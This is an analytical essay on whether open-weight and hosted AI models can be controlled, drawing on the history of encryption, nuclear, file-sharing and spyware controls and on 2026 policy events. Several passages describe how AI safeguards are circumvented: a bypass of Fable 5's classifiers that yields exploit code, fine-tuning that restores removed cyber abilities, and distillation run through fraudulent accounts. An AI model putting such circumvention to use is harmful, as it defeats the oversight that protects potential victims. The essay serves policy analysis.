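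Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, and an appeals panel ruled against the licensing rules in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment covers source code, without deciding whether the export rules violated it. The courts never finally settled that question, and it is even less clear whether their reasoning extends to model weights, which nobody writes or reads as text.

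From January 2000, American companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan credit both court rulings and executive action for the relaxing of the export limits. Commercial pressure also contributed, because American software firms were losing sales to foreign competitors that faced no such limits. Kapoor and Narayanan add that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

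Governments then looked for places where messages exist in readable form. In 1993 the American government had already proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while officials held a spare key, but hardly anyone bought it. Later, governments ordered service providers to hand over data, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described secret American efforts to weaken commercial encryption products. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help it open a dead attacker's iPhone, then dropped the request after paying an outside party for a way to unlock it. Investigators could still read many suspects' messages, but they could no longer control who used encryption.

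### Nuclear weapons

Secrecy protected the American monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) recounts that an American intelligence report from August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

Most forecasters then made the opposite mistake. The table compares three forecasts with what happened. It counts Israel as a nuclear-armed state from 1967 and India from its first test in 1974.

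| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, February 1963 | Eight new nuclear states within about a decade | Two by 1973 (China and Israel) |
| President Kennedy, March 1963 | 10 nuclear powers by 1970, 15 or 20 by 1975 | 6 in 1970, 7 in 1975 |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | Up to 32 by 1995 | 8 |

Yusuf reports Kennedy's figure for the 1970s as 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but in *The President's News Conference* (1963) Kennedy was referring to the total, which was four in 1963. Today there are nine nuclear-armed states, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The lower outcome doesn't prove Kennedy wrong, because he was warning of what might happen if talks on a test ban failed.

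The physical reason for this small number is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons makers typically raise this to around 90 percent in large, specialised plants. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none has gone missing. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was meant to prevent access to weapons while directing the use of civilian nuclear technology, which its members could still have.

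The nuclear non-proliferation system began weak and became stronger. Carl Robichaud's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, in Asterisk, describes how exporting countries drew up a list of sensitive equipment in 1974, the year of India's nuclear test, and would sell it only under IAEA inspection. Under the basic agreements, inspectors checked only what states declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until its defeat in 1991. The IAEA responded with an agreement that gives inspectors more access and is now in force in 140 states.

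Robichaud argues that most governments did not build a nuclear bomb mainly because they weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. Security guarantees from the superpowers reduced the advantages, while sanctions, export controls and the threat of air strikes added to the disadvantages. Yusuf likewise finds that early forecasters paid too much attention to technical ability and too little to intent. For example, Beaton and John Maddox published an estimate in 1962 that Canada could have built a bomb from 1957, but it never did.

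Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. One of the 10, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons. If 10 of the 17 countries that launched a programme succeeded, scarce material can't be the whole reason there are only nine nuclear powers. But those 17 were probably the most determined, and the cost and visibility of enrichment may have deterred some of the others.

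Preventing new countries from getting the bomb did little to limit the arsenals of countries that already had it. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. SIPRI estimates the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and expects it to start rising again. It also thinks the non-proliferation regime is weakening. In May 2026, the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

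### File-sharing

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy music from each other's computers. The songs travelled directly between users, but Napster's servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies sued that December. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), an appeals court found the company probably liable because it knew about infringing files and could block access to them through its index. Napster couldn't filter well enough to satisfy the trial judge and shut down its service in July 2001.

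Newer networks had no central index. On Gnutella, each computer passed a search to its neighbours, which passed it on until a counter in the message ran out. If every computer reaches three new ones and the counter allows seven steps, a search covers 3 + 3² + … + 3⁷ = 3,279 computers. The record companies had no central server to switch off, and the software's developers could neither see nor block individual songs.

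The companies instead took action against developers and users. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a developer who promotes a program as a tool for infringement is liable for infringement by its users. Grokster closed, but people moved to other programs. Between 2003 and 2008, the American record industry also took legal action against about 35,000 individuals, a tiny fraction of the people sharing music.

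Intermediaries still had some influence. Courts in several countries ordered internet providers to block well-known pirate sites, which stopped casual visitors more than determined ones. Legal services probably did more to reduce piracy. Apple's music store, which opened in 2003, and Spotify, which launched in 2008, were quicker and more reliable than searching for pirated files. Recorded-music revenue fell by roughly 40 percent between 1999 and 2014, partly because of copying and partly because buyers could now purchase one song instead of an album. It then grew again as people paid for streaming.

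The record companies tried to stop the copying and failed. They later limited the harm to their business by licensing services that most listeners preferred.

### Commercial spyware

Spyware gets around encryption by secretly entering a phone and reading the messages on it. Private companies sell it to governments, some of which have used it against journalists and political opponents. The first international controls on spyware coincided with revelations of such abuses in 2013, according to Korzak (2025) in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*. That year, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate their export rules for arms and related technology, added spyware to its list. Each member decides for itself which exports to license.

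The list covered systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusive software, but not the software itself. Security researchers protested that the list could also cover the tools they used to find and report flaws, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for that work.

Companies could also get around national licences by operating from other countries. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), some states never joined the arrangement and others enforced it loosely. The Israeli company QuaDream set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports. Governments were unreliable regulators because many of them bought spyware themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) criticised Greece, Italy and Singapore for their records with spyware, and Cyprus for letting questionable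 vendors exploit its lax rules.

The United States turned to sanctions on named firms. In November 2021 it began requiring Americans to get a licence before exporting to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. It imposed the same rule on the vendor Intellexa in 2023 and froze the American assets of Intellexa's founder in 2024. These measures acted on the companies' suppliers, banks and investors, wherever the companies were based. They hurt individual firms, but the Atlantic Council found that founders and staff routinely reappear at new ones.

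Such pressure can work because a customer needs more than a copy of the program. Spyware enters a phone through flaws that the phone's maker hasn't repaired, and once the maker repairs them, the vendor has to find others. In 2015 hackers published the source code and internal files of the Italian vendor Hacking Team. Within days, criminals began using its attacks on Adobe Flash, and Adobe released repairs. Anyone could copy the files, but much of their value depended on flaws that soon disappeared from updated computers.

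### Where control lasted

The table sets out what each controller acted on and what it could still do after the technology had spread.

| Technology | Object of control | What users still needed from others | Control that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Developers | Nothing beyond a copy | Access to particular devices and accounts |
| Nuclear weapons | Material and equipment | Uranium or plutonium, or the plants to make them | Few new nuclear states |
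| File-sharing | Napster's index, then developers and users | An internet connection | Some blocking, and legal services that drew users away |
| Spyware | Exports by country, then named firms | New flaws and technical support | Pressure on vendors' finances |

Control lasted longest where users needed a scarce physical input or an intermediary they couldn't easily replace, and it failed where they needed only a file. Nuclear weapons fit both parts of this pattern, since knowledge of how to build a bomb spread quickly while the material stayed scarce. Four hand-picked cases can only suggest a pattern, however, and this one doesn't easily explain why some governments that could have built a bomb didn't.

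Few states appear to have biological weapons, but scarcity and inspection can't explain much of this. Microbes reproduce themselves, much of the equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines, and the 1972 treaty that bans the weapons has no inspectors. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He argues that the ban probably reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs, even though the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

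Trager also explains that the ban was relatively easy to agree on because some powerful countries thought biological weapons were less effective than other weapons they already had. Control by consent worked partly because governments didn't much want what they gave up. Skill has also been scarce among small groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and made nobody ill, in part because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

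Biological weapons therefore show that control can survive without a scarce input if those who could obtain the technology choose not to. But this depends heavily on how many potential users there are. If 1 percent of them do not hold back, that means about two of the world's 190 or so states, but 10,000 out of a million individuals. Trager believes that regimes able to punish violators can greatly slow the spread even of software. That is plausible for software held by a few identifiable organisations, but the 35,000 file-sharing cases are a discouraging precedent for punishing a large, scattered population.

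### Acting before the harm is known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control technologies. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changes are slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early twentieth-century British commission that thought the motor car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma, so he advised decision-makers to prefer options whose errors they could detect early and correct cheaply.

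Acting early has its own risks. The American government restricted encryption before anyone knew how much ordinary commerce would come to rely on it. Nuclear weapons fit the dilemma less well. Their consequences were plain in 1945, yet control became stronger over the following decades. This was because new bombs still needed scarce material, which gave governments time to learn from the Indian and Iraqi nuclear programs.

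The dilemma is especially severe for open-weight models because developers lose control all at once, rather than gradually as people come to depend on the model. A developer can easily withhold the file until the day of publication, but nobody can recall it afterward. Tests before release reveal some dangers, but users may later modify the model or combine it with tools that the testers didn't have. By Collingridge's reasoning, a developer who is unsure should offer a new model as a hosted service first, because it can withdraw the service if the model turns out to be dangerous. This helps only for the few months until another developer publishes an equally capable model.

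### Where AI differs

People who want international control of AI often take nuclear weapons as their model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) objected that AI development is spread over tens of firms and many countries, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology is. Robichaud thinks computing power could be AI's equivalent of enriched uranium, while Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent. Both views are partly right. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips, which is why governments restrict their export. But once a model is trained, it can be copied any number of times, whereas every bomb needs its own uranium.

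Inspection is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. The IAEA knows which activities lead to a bomb, but Robichaud points out that nobody agrees on which activities to look for with AI. Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that inspection on the nuclear model is no longer enough once people can run strong models on their own hardware, because nobody can detect misuse or check what a copy is for. They wrote after DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model, and they exaggerate how many people can run the largest models themselves, since those need a data-centre server. A user who rents a server still depends on its owner. Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments might have to rebuild their controls every few years for AI and whatever follows it, which they did not have to do for nuclear weapons.

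This need for hardware also makes AI different from encryption. PGP ran on computers that people already owned, so they needed only the file to use it. Today that is true only of smaller AI models.

Legal AI services will probably do less to curb misuse than legal music services did to curb piracy. A listener who pays for Spotify gets the same song that a pirate would have copied. Someone who wants a model's help planning an attack can't get it from a hosted service that refuses such requests, so better or cheaper services will mostly draw harmless users away from unrestricted models. Still, if most paying customers switch, fewer companies may be willing to publish and host those models.

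AI could also weaken the remaining control over spyware. Customers still depend on vendors because vendors employ people who keep finding new flaws. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from flaws that were already public, so it did not do the hardest part of a vendor's work, which is finding them. If downloadable models become able to find new flaws in well-defended phones, a government or criminal group with a suitable server could do without the vendor, and sanctions on the vendor's banks and investors would no longer affect that government or group.

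## Can developers be controlled when there are many of them?

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it alone decides who can use the model. Laws use this period to place duties on the developer, which may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, report accidents, protect the weights against theft and sometimes withhold the model. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, combined European and Californian requirements into a sample framework. Before deciding whether to proceed with development, release or use, the developer compares its test results with a set of risk tiers and then checks whether its safeguards are strong enough for the level of risk it has found.

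Developers have to test a model before publishing its weights because they can't take the weights back afterward. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually disappeared, but copies still circulate. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, and its chief executive said this was because published weights can't be taken back, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*. The company published the model the following month.

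### Who the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its strictest duties, which include testing, incident reports and cybersecurity, apply mainly to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the European Commission can designate others. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties concern only those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but the law doesn't forbid any release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and Illinois has passed its own law on frontier developers. Thresholds like these leave out developers who reach dangerous abilities with little compute. According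 to the technology newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had crossed 10²⁶ operations by 20 October 2026, and the largest had taken about 2 × 10²⁵. California's threshold therefore covers none of them, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is below the European one too. The laws also usually don't cover people who fine-tune another developer's model with modest compute.

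### One optimistic developer is enough

Even if every developer tested its models and wanted to avoid harm, a harmful release would be more likely with many developers than with few. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when each of several actors can do something alone that affects everybody, and each judges separately whether it would do good. All their judgements contain some error. If the act is harmful, most of them will see this and hold back, but any actor that overestimates the benefits enough will go ahead. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

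Suppose that several developers have models of similar strength, and that publishing any one of them would do more harm than good. Each developer has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they judge independently, the chance that all N of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of developers | At least one release if p = 5% | At least one release if p = 1% |
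|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

To keep the total chance at 5 percent with twenty developers, each could be wrong only about once in 400 such decisions. Twenty is a plausible number. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment by the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight models. At p = 5 percent, the chance of a release from those seven alone is 30 percent.

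Even developers who aren't reckless can approve a harmful release. Suppose each developer's estimate of a release's net benefit is off by an independent random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 5 percent chance of approving a release whose true value is −1.64. The most optimistic developer overestimates by an average of 1.16 in a group of five and 1.87 in a group of twenty, and an overestimate of 1.87 is enough to make this harmful release look beneficial.

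Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the whole group's judgement, for example by following a majority vote. With five developers and p = 5 percent, the chance of a wrong decision is about 0.1 percent under a majority vote, because at least three developers would have to be wrong, compared with 23 percent when each acts alone. But a vote helps only if the losers accept the result, and a developer that stands to earn money from a release has a reason to reject a vote against it.

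### Developers who influence each other

The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently, which is unrealistic because they use similar tests, read the same research and watch what their competitors release.

Shared errors make a harmful release less likely than the formula suggests. Suppose that nine times out of ten the danger is obvious and every developer holds back. One time in ten the usual tests miss it, and each developer then has an even chance of publishing. Each developer still makes a mistake 5 percent of the time, but with twenty developers the chance of at least one release is about 10 percent instead of 64 percent. Adding more developers can't push that chance above 10 percent, because all the risk comes from the occasions when the tests fail.

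Competition has the opposite effect. Once one company has published a dangerous model, a second company adds little harm by publishing a similar one, and it may lose customers if it holds back. A company that expects a rival to publish soon may also see little reason to wait. Watching each other can therefore make developers' decisions more alike and raise p for all of them.

Developers in the same country also share a government. If twenty developers work in two countries, and each country's regulator makes one decision for all of its developers with a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one release falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent. The number of separate judgements matters more than the number of firms. This assumes regulators are willing to refuse a release and able to enforce the refusal. In late 2026, China began to show how far it might go in doing so.

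### China's draft export ban

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November. The only rule that took effect at once requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. It also covers exports already under way. Two days after the comment period closed, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still classed all 40 entries as proposals in its *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). It counted six export bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

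The ministry explained the proposal in a set of answers to journalists, which ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprinted. The table combines them with the announcement.

| Technology or activity | Treatment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer or licensing of any listed technology abroad | Registration beforehand | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Export ban | Proposed |
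| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Export licence | Proposed |
| Core technology of the largest or leading models, including weights | Export licence | Proposed |
| Open-sourcing of AI technology that needs a licence | Automatic licence | Proposed |
| Foreign customers' access to a hosted model | Outside the controls | Proposed |

A model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use. ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Developers could choose to stay just below the parameter limit, but that would interfere with their plans. Alibaba said in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert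 control over key tech* (2026).

The draft would place few restrictions on open weights. Anything already public would be exempt, and the ministry promised that companies could open-source a restricted technology almost as soon as they declared it. ChinaTalk pointed out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about three weeks after the registration duty began, so the duty evidently didn't stop a large release.

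Still, officials who grant automatic licences know about each release and could later start to refuse some. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop open model releases but is choosing not to for now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, recalls that observers had predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force developers to close their models, but the releases continued. President Xi Jinping publicly called for open source and openness in July 2026.

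The ban on malicious code is harder to define. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe the banned uses as those aimed at sensitive targets such as critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, while tools that serve both attackers and defenders would need only a licence. A general model that writes good software can usually write some malicious software too. Its developer can't easily tell in advance whether officials would ban it or require a licence, and that uncertainty gives developers a reason to remove offensive abilities.

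### How Chinese developers responded

Several companies did so within weeks. Ding and Anderson reported in Business Standard in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

The timing suggests that the draft had an effect, but the companies had other reasons. They had known for months that rules might come, because the ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer to discuss limits on both hosted and open-weight models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may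 also earn more from a model that customers can use only through its service.

Removing attack material from the training data makes a model less useful to criminals, but Ding and Anderson quote the founder of a Chinese safety company who says that no current method removes the risk completely. A buyer with suitable examples and some compute can also restore part of the ability by fine-tuning. In August, before the draft existed, Z.ai instead reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, then published the weights. These warnings can reduce harm, but they leave the ability in the model, and Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on Firefox.

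### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, including when it would withhold a model's weights. The document had disappeared from its website by the next day, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), and readers had to rely on saved copies. It is therefore uncertain whether the policy still stands.

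In the document, DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights and sets conditions for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It sorts models into three levels, which ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises.

| Level | Ability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
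| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, tests without safeguards and explicit approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that leaves a documented safety margin |

A red line marks a level of danger that a release must not reach. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each specifies where the model runs, who might misuse it and what the model would enable them to do. When DeepSeek tests a model meant for download, it leaves out the filters that protect its own service, because the download doesn't include them. It can approve a model for its website but refuse to publish the weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. DeepSeek has not yet said that it will withhold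 any particular model.

Much depends on how strictly DeepSeek applies these rules to itself. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the policy is overseen by a committee of at least seven of the company's own staff, from management, safety, legal, product and other teams. DeepSeek needs to document the safety margin for an L3 model only internally. But it commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published the results in November, so outsiders have some means of checking.

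The levels also depend on what other developers do. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that finds flaws in hospital software better than any published model, which puts it at L2. If a rival then publishes a slightly stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only an ordinary assessment. This is defensible for a single company, since withholding a model weaker than one already public prevents little harm. But if every developer followed this rule, one mistaken release would relax the conditions for all the others, and the most optimistic developer would again set the standard.

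### What a ban on publishing weights would require

A government that didn't want to rely only on company policies could forbid the publication of certain model weights. It would first have to define which ones. A limit based on training compute misses developers who can build equally capable models with less compute, and developers can design around a limit on the number of parameters. A limit based on dangerous abilities fits the purpose best, but somebody has to test each model before publication.

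The government would also need the power to refuse a release, and rules for modified versions. Otherwise a developer could publish a slightly weaker model, and users could restore the missing ability. Finally, other governments would have to join in. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American ban would remove few of the strongest open models. A Chinese ban would remove most of them, but neither ban would affect copies people already have.

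In the United States, a ban would also face the free-speech objection that Bernstein raised against the encryption rules. Supporters of this objection argue that publishing weights, like publishing source code, communicates information that researchers study and build on. Opponents reply that nobody reads weights as text, and that people download them mainly to run them, as they would a machine. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections.

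If weights are speech, the form of the ban matters, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal and carry the burden of proof. A regulator could meet these conditions for an obviously dangerous model, but it would be harder if thorough tests took months, or if the regulator had to reveal in court how the model could help an attacker.

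A court might instead treat a ban as a rule about what weights do, more than about any ideas in them. The government would then have to show that the ban serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A narrow rule for models that had failed specific tests would have a fair chance of meeting this standard, but a ban on all large open-weight models would have a much smaller chance.

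### How capabilities escape a developer's control

A developer that withholds its weights can still lose much of their value through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the stronger model's answers. If the answers include worked solutions, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the results.

DeepSeek tested how well this works in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, a much larger model. The Qwen model then scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model through trial and error, it scored 47 percent.

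Hosted providers can look for distillers among their customers, but a distiller can divide the work among many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily look like an ordinary customer's use.

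Refusals give some protection against distillation. If a hosted model declines to write cyberattacks, its answers contain few examples of them, and a model trained on those answers learns less about attacking. The trained model can still become a better programmer, though, and its developer can train it on attacks later.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would take a little over three hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. If a company with a similar file limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 13 days, giving the company much more time to notice. Insiders and trusted partners are also a risk. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. A thief who keeps the weights private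 adds only one more holder, but posting them has the same effect as a developer publishing them. Outlook India reported that Chinese officials have suggested treating the theft or leak of private AI systems as a national-security offence.

New developers also weaken control, but more slowly. Because a given level of ability takes less and less compute, more firms can now train a model as good as GPT-4 than could in 2023, and more will eventually be able to train models like those that worry governments today. Existing firms can also move to another country, but governments don't always accept this. Manus, a Chinese company that builds AI agents, moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review still led to the deal being reversed.

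### How far control over developers reaches

Governments can keep track of the largest developers fairly well, because few companies can train a frontier model. They know less about what those companies find in their tests unless a law requires reports. They also may not notice a small firm that distils a stronger model until the firm publishes the result.

Governments can intervene forcefully before a release. In June 2026, for instance, the American government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. But each government can give such orders only to companies within its reach, and the orders change very little once the weights are public.

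Coverage is the weakest point. Most duties reduce harm somewhat with each firm that complies, but nine developers who withhold their weights achieve almost nothing if a tenth publishes an equally capable model. A restriction on publishing weights therefore has to cover almost every developer. The United States and China could come close to that at the frontier, where nearly all the developers are theirs, but they would have to want the same thing at the same time. For capabilities that developers can reach with much less compute, even an agreement between the two would leave out a growing number of firms.

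How long control over developers lasts depends on the least restrained capable developer. Open-weight models currently match a new frontier capability after roughly four to eight months. If the leading Chinese companies withheld their most dangerous models, this delay would probably grow, because the remaining open-weight developers are further behind. Control over developers can therefore keep a newly dangerous capability scarce for a while, perhaps longer than it does now, but it can't limit who has the capability once one developer has published it.

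## Can deployments be controlled when anyone can run a copy?

A deployment is a running copy of a model together with its users, the tools it can call (such as a web browser or a command line) and its permissions (such as access to a company's email). One model can have several deployments. For example, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

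Whoever hosts a deployment can check who its users are, refuse their requests, log what they do, update the safeguards and switch the model off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like an attack. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who finds a small gap in the filter usually gets only harmless material. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which gives it time to study attempts to get around the safeguards.

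### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, an order from the American government led Anthropic to shut off both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and within hours Anthropic had cut off access for every customer, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

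The dispute began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and the flaws minor.

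Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws and reported that several weaker models could find them all. It also reported that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Lutnick gave no technical reasons in his letter to weigh against it.

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99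 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

### What the recall achieved

Anthropic withdrew a product in one evening from what it described as hundreds of millions of people, and restored it less than three weeks later. That is about as complete as a recall can be, and it was possible because every request, from any country and through any reseller, went to a machine that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners ran.

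Anthropic had recalled a service, but whether that also removed a capability depended on what other models could do. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and nobody outside the company could use it for two weeks, until its partial return on 26 June. But the ability that had prompted the order was apparently available from several competitors throughout.

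The order also covered accounts that Anthropic couldn't identify. An ordinary account comes with an email address and a payment card, neither of which proves citizenship, so Anthropic switched off all accounts. The list of 26 June worked better because it named organisations, which a host can identify far more easily than each user's nationality.

Passport checks at sign-up wouldn't have fully solved the problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many people use a model through a sales platform or coding tool their employer has connected to it. The model's host sees the employer's account, and only the employer knows which employee typed the request.

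### Is access to a hosted model an export?

American export rules cover technology as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules treat the release as an export to that person's home country, or a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence, without public consultation. It had done this before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to limit access to an AI model.

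*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the order's legal basis plausible but separated three things it might cover. The model's weights most clearly count as technology, but customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a rule about weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. The model's outputs might also count, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Access itself is the hardest case, because the government hasn't traditionally treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

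Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that access amounts to a slow release, because a rival can use enough answers to distil the model. The essay compares this with compiled software, which engineers can sometimes turn back into readable source code with great effort. Even so, the rules don't treat giving a foreigner compiled software as a deemed export.

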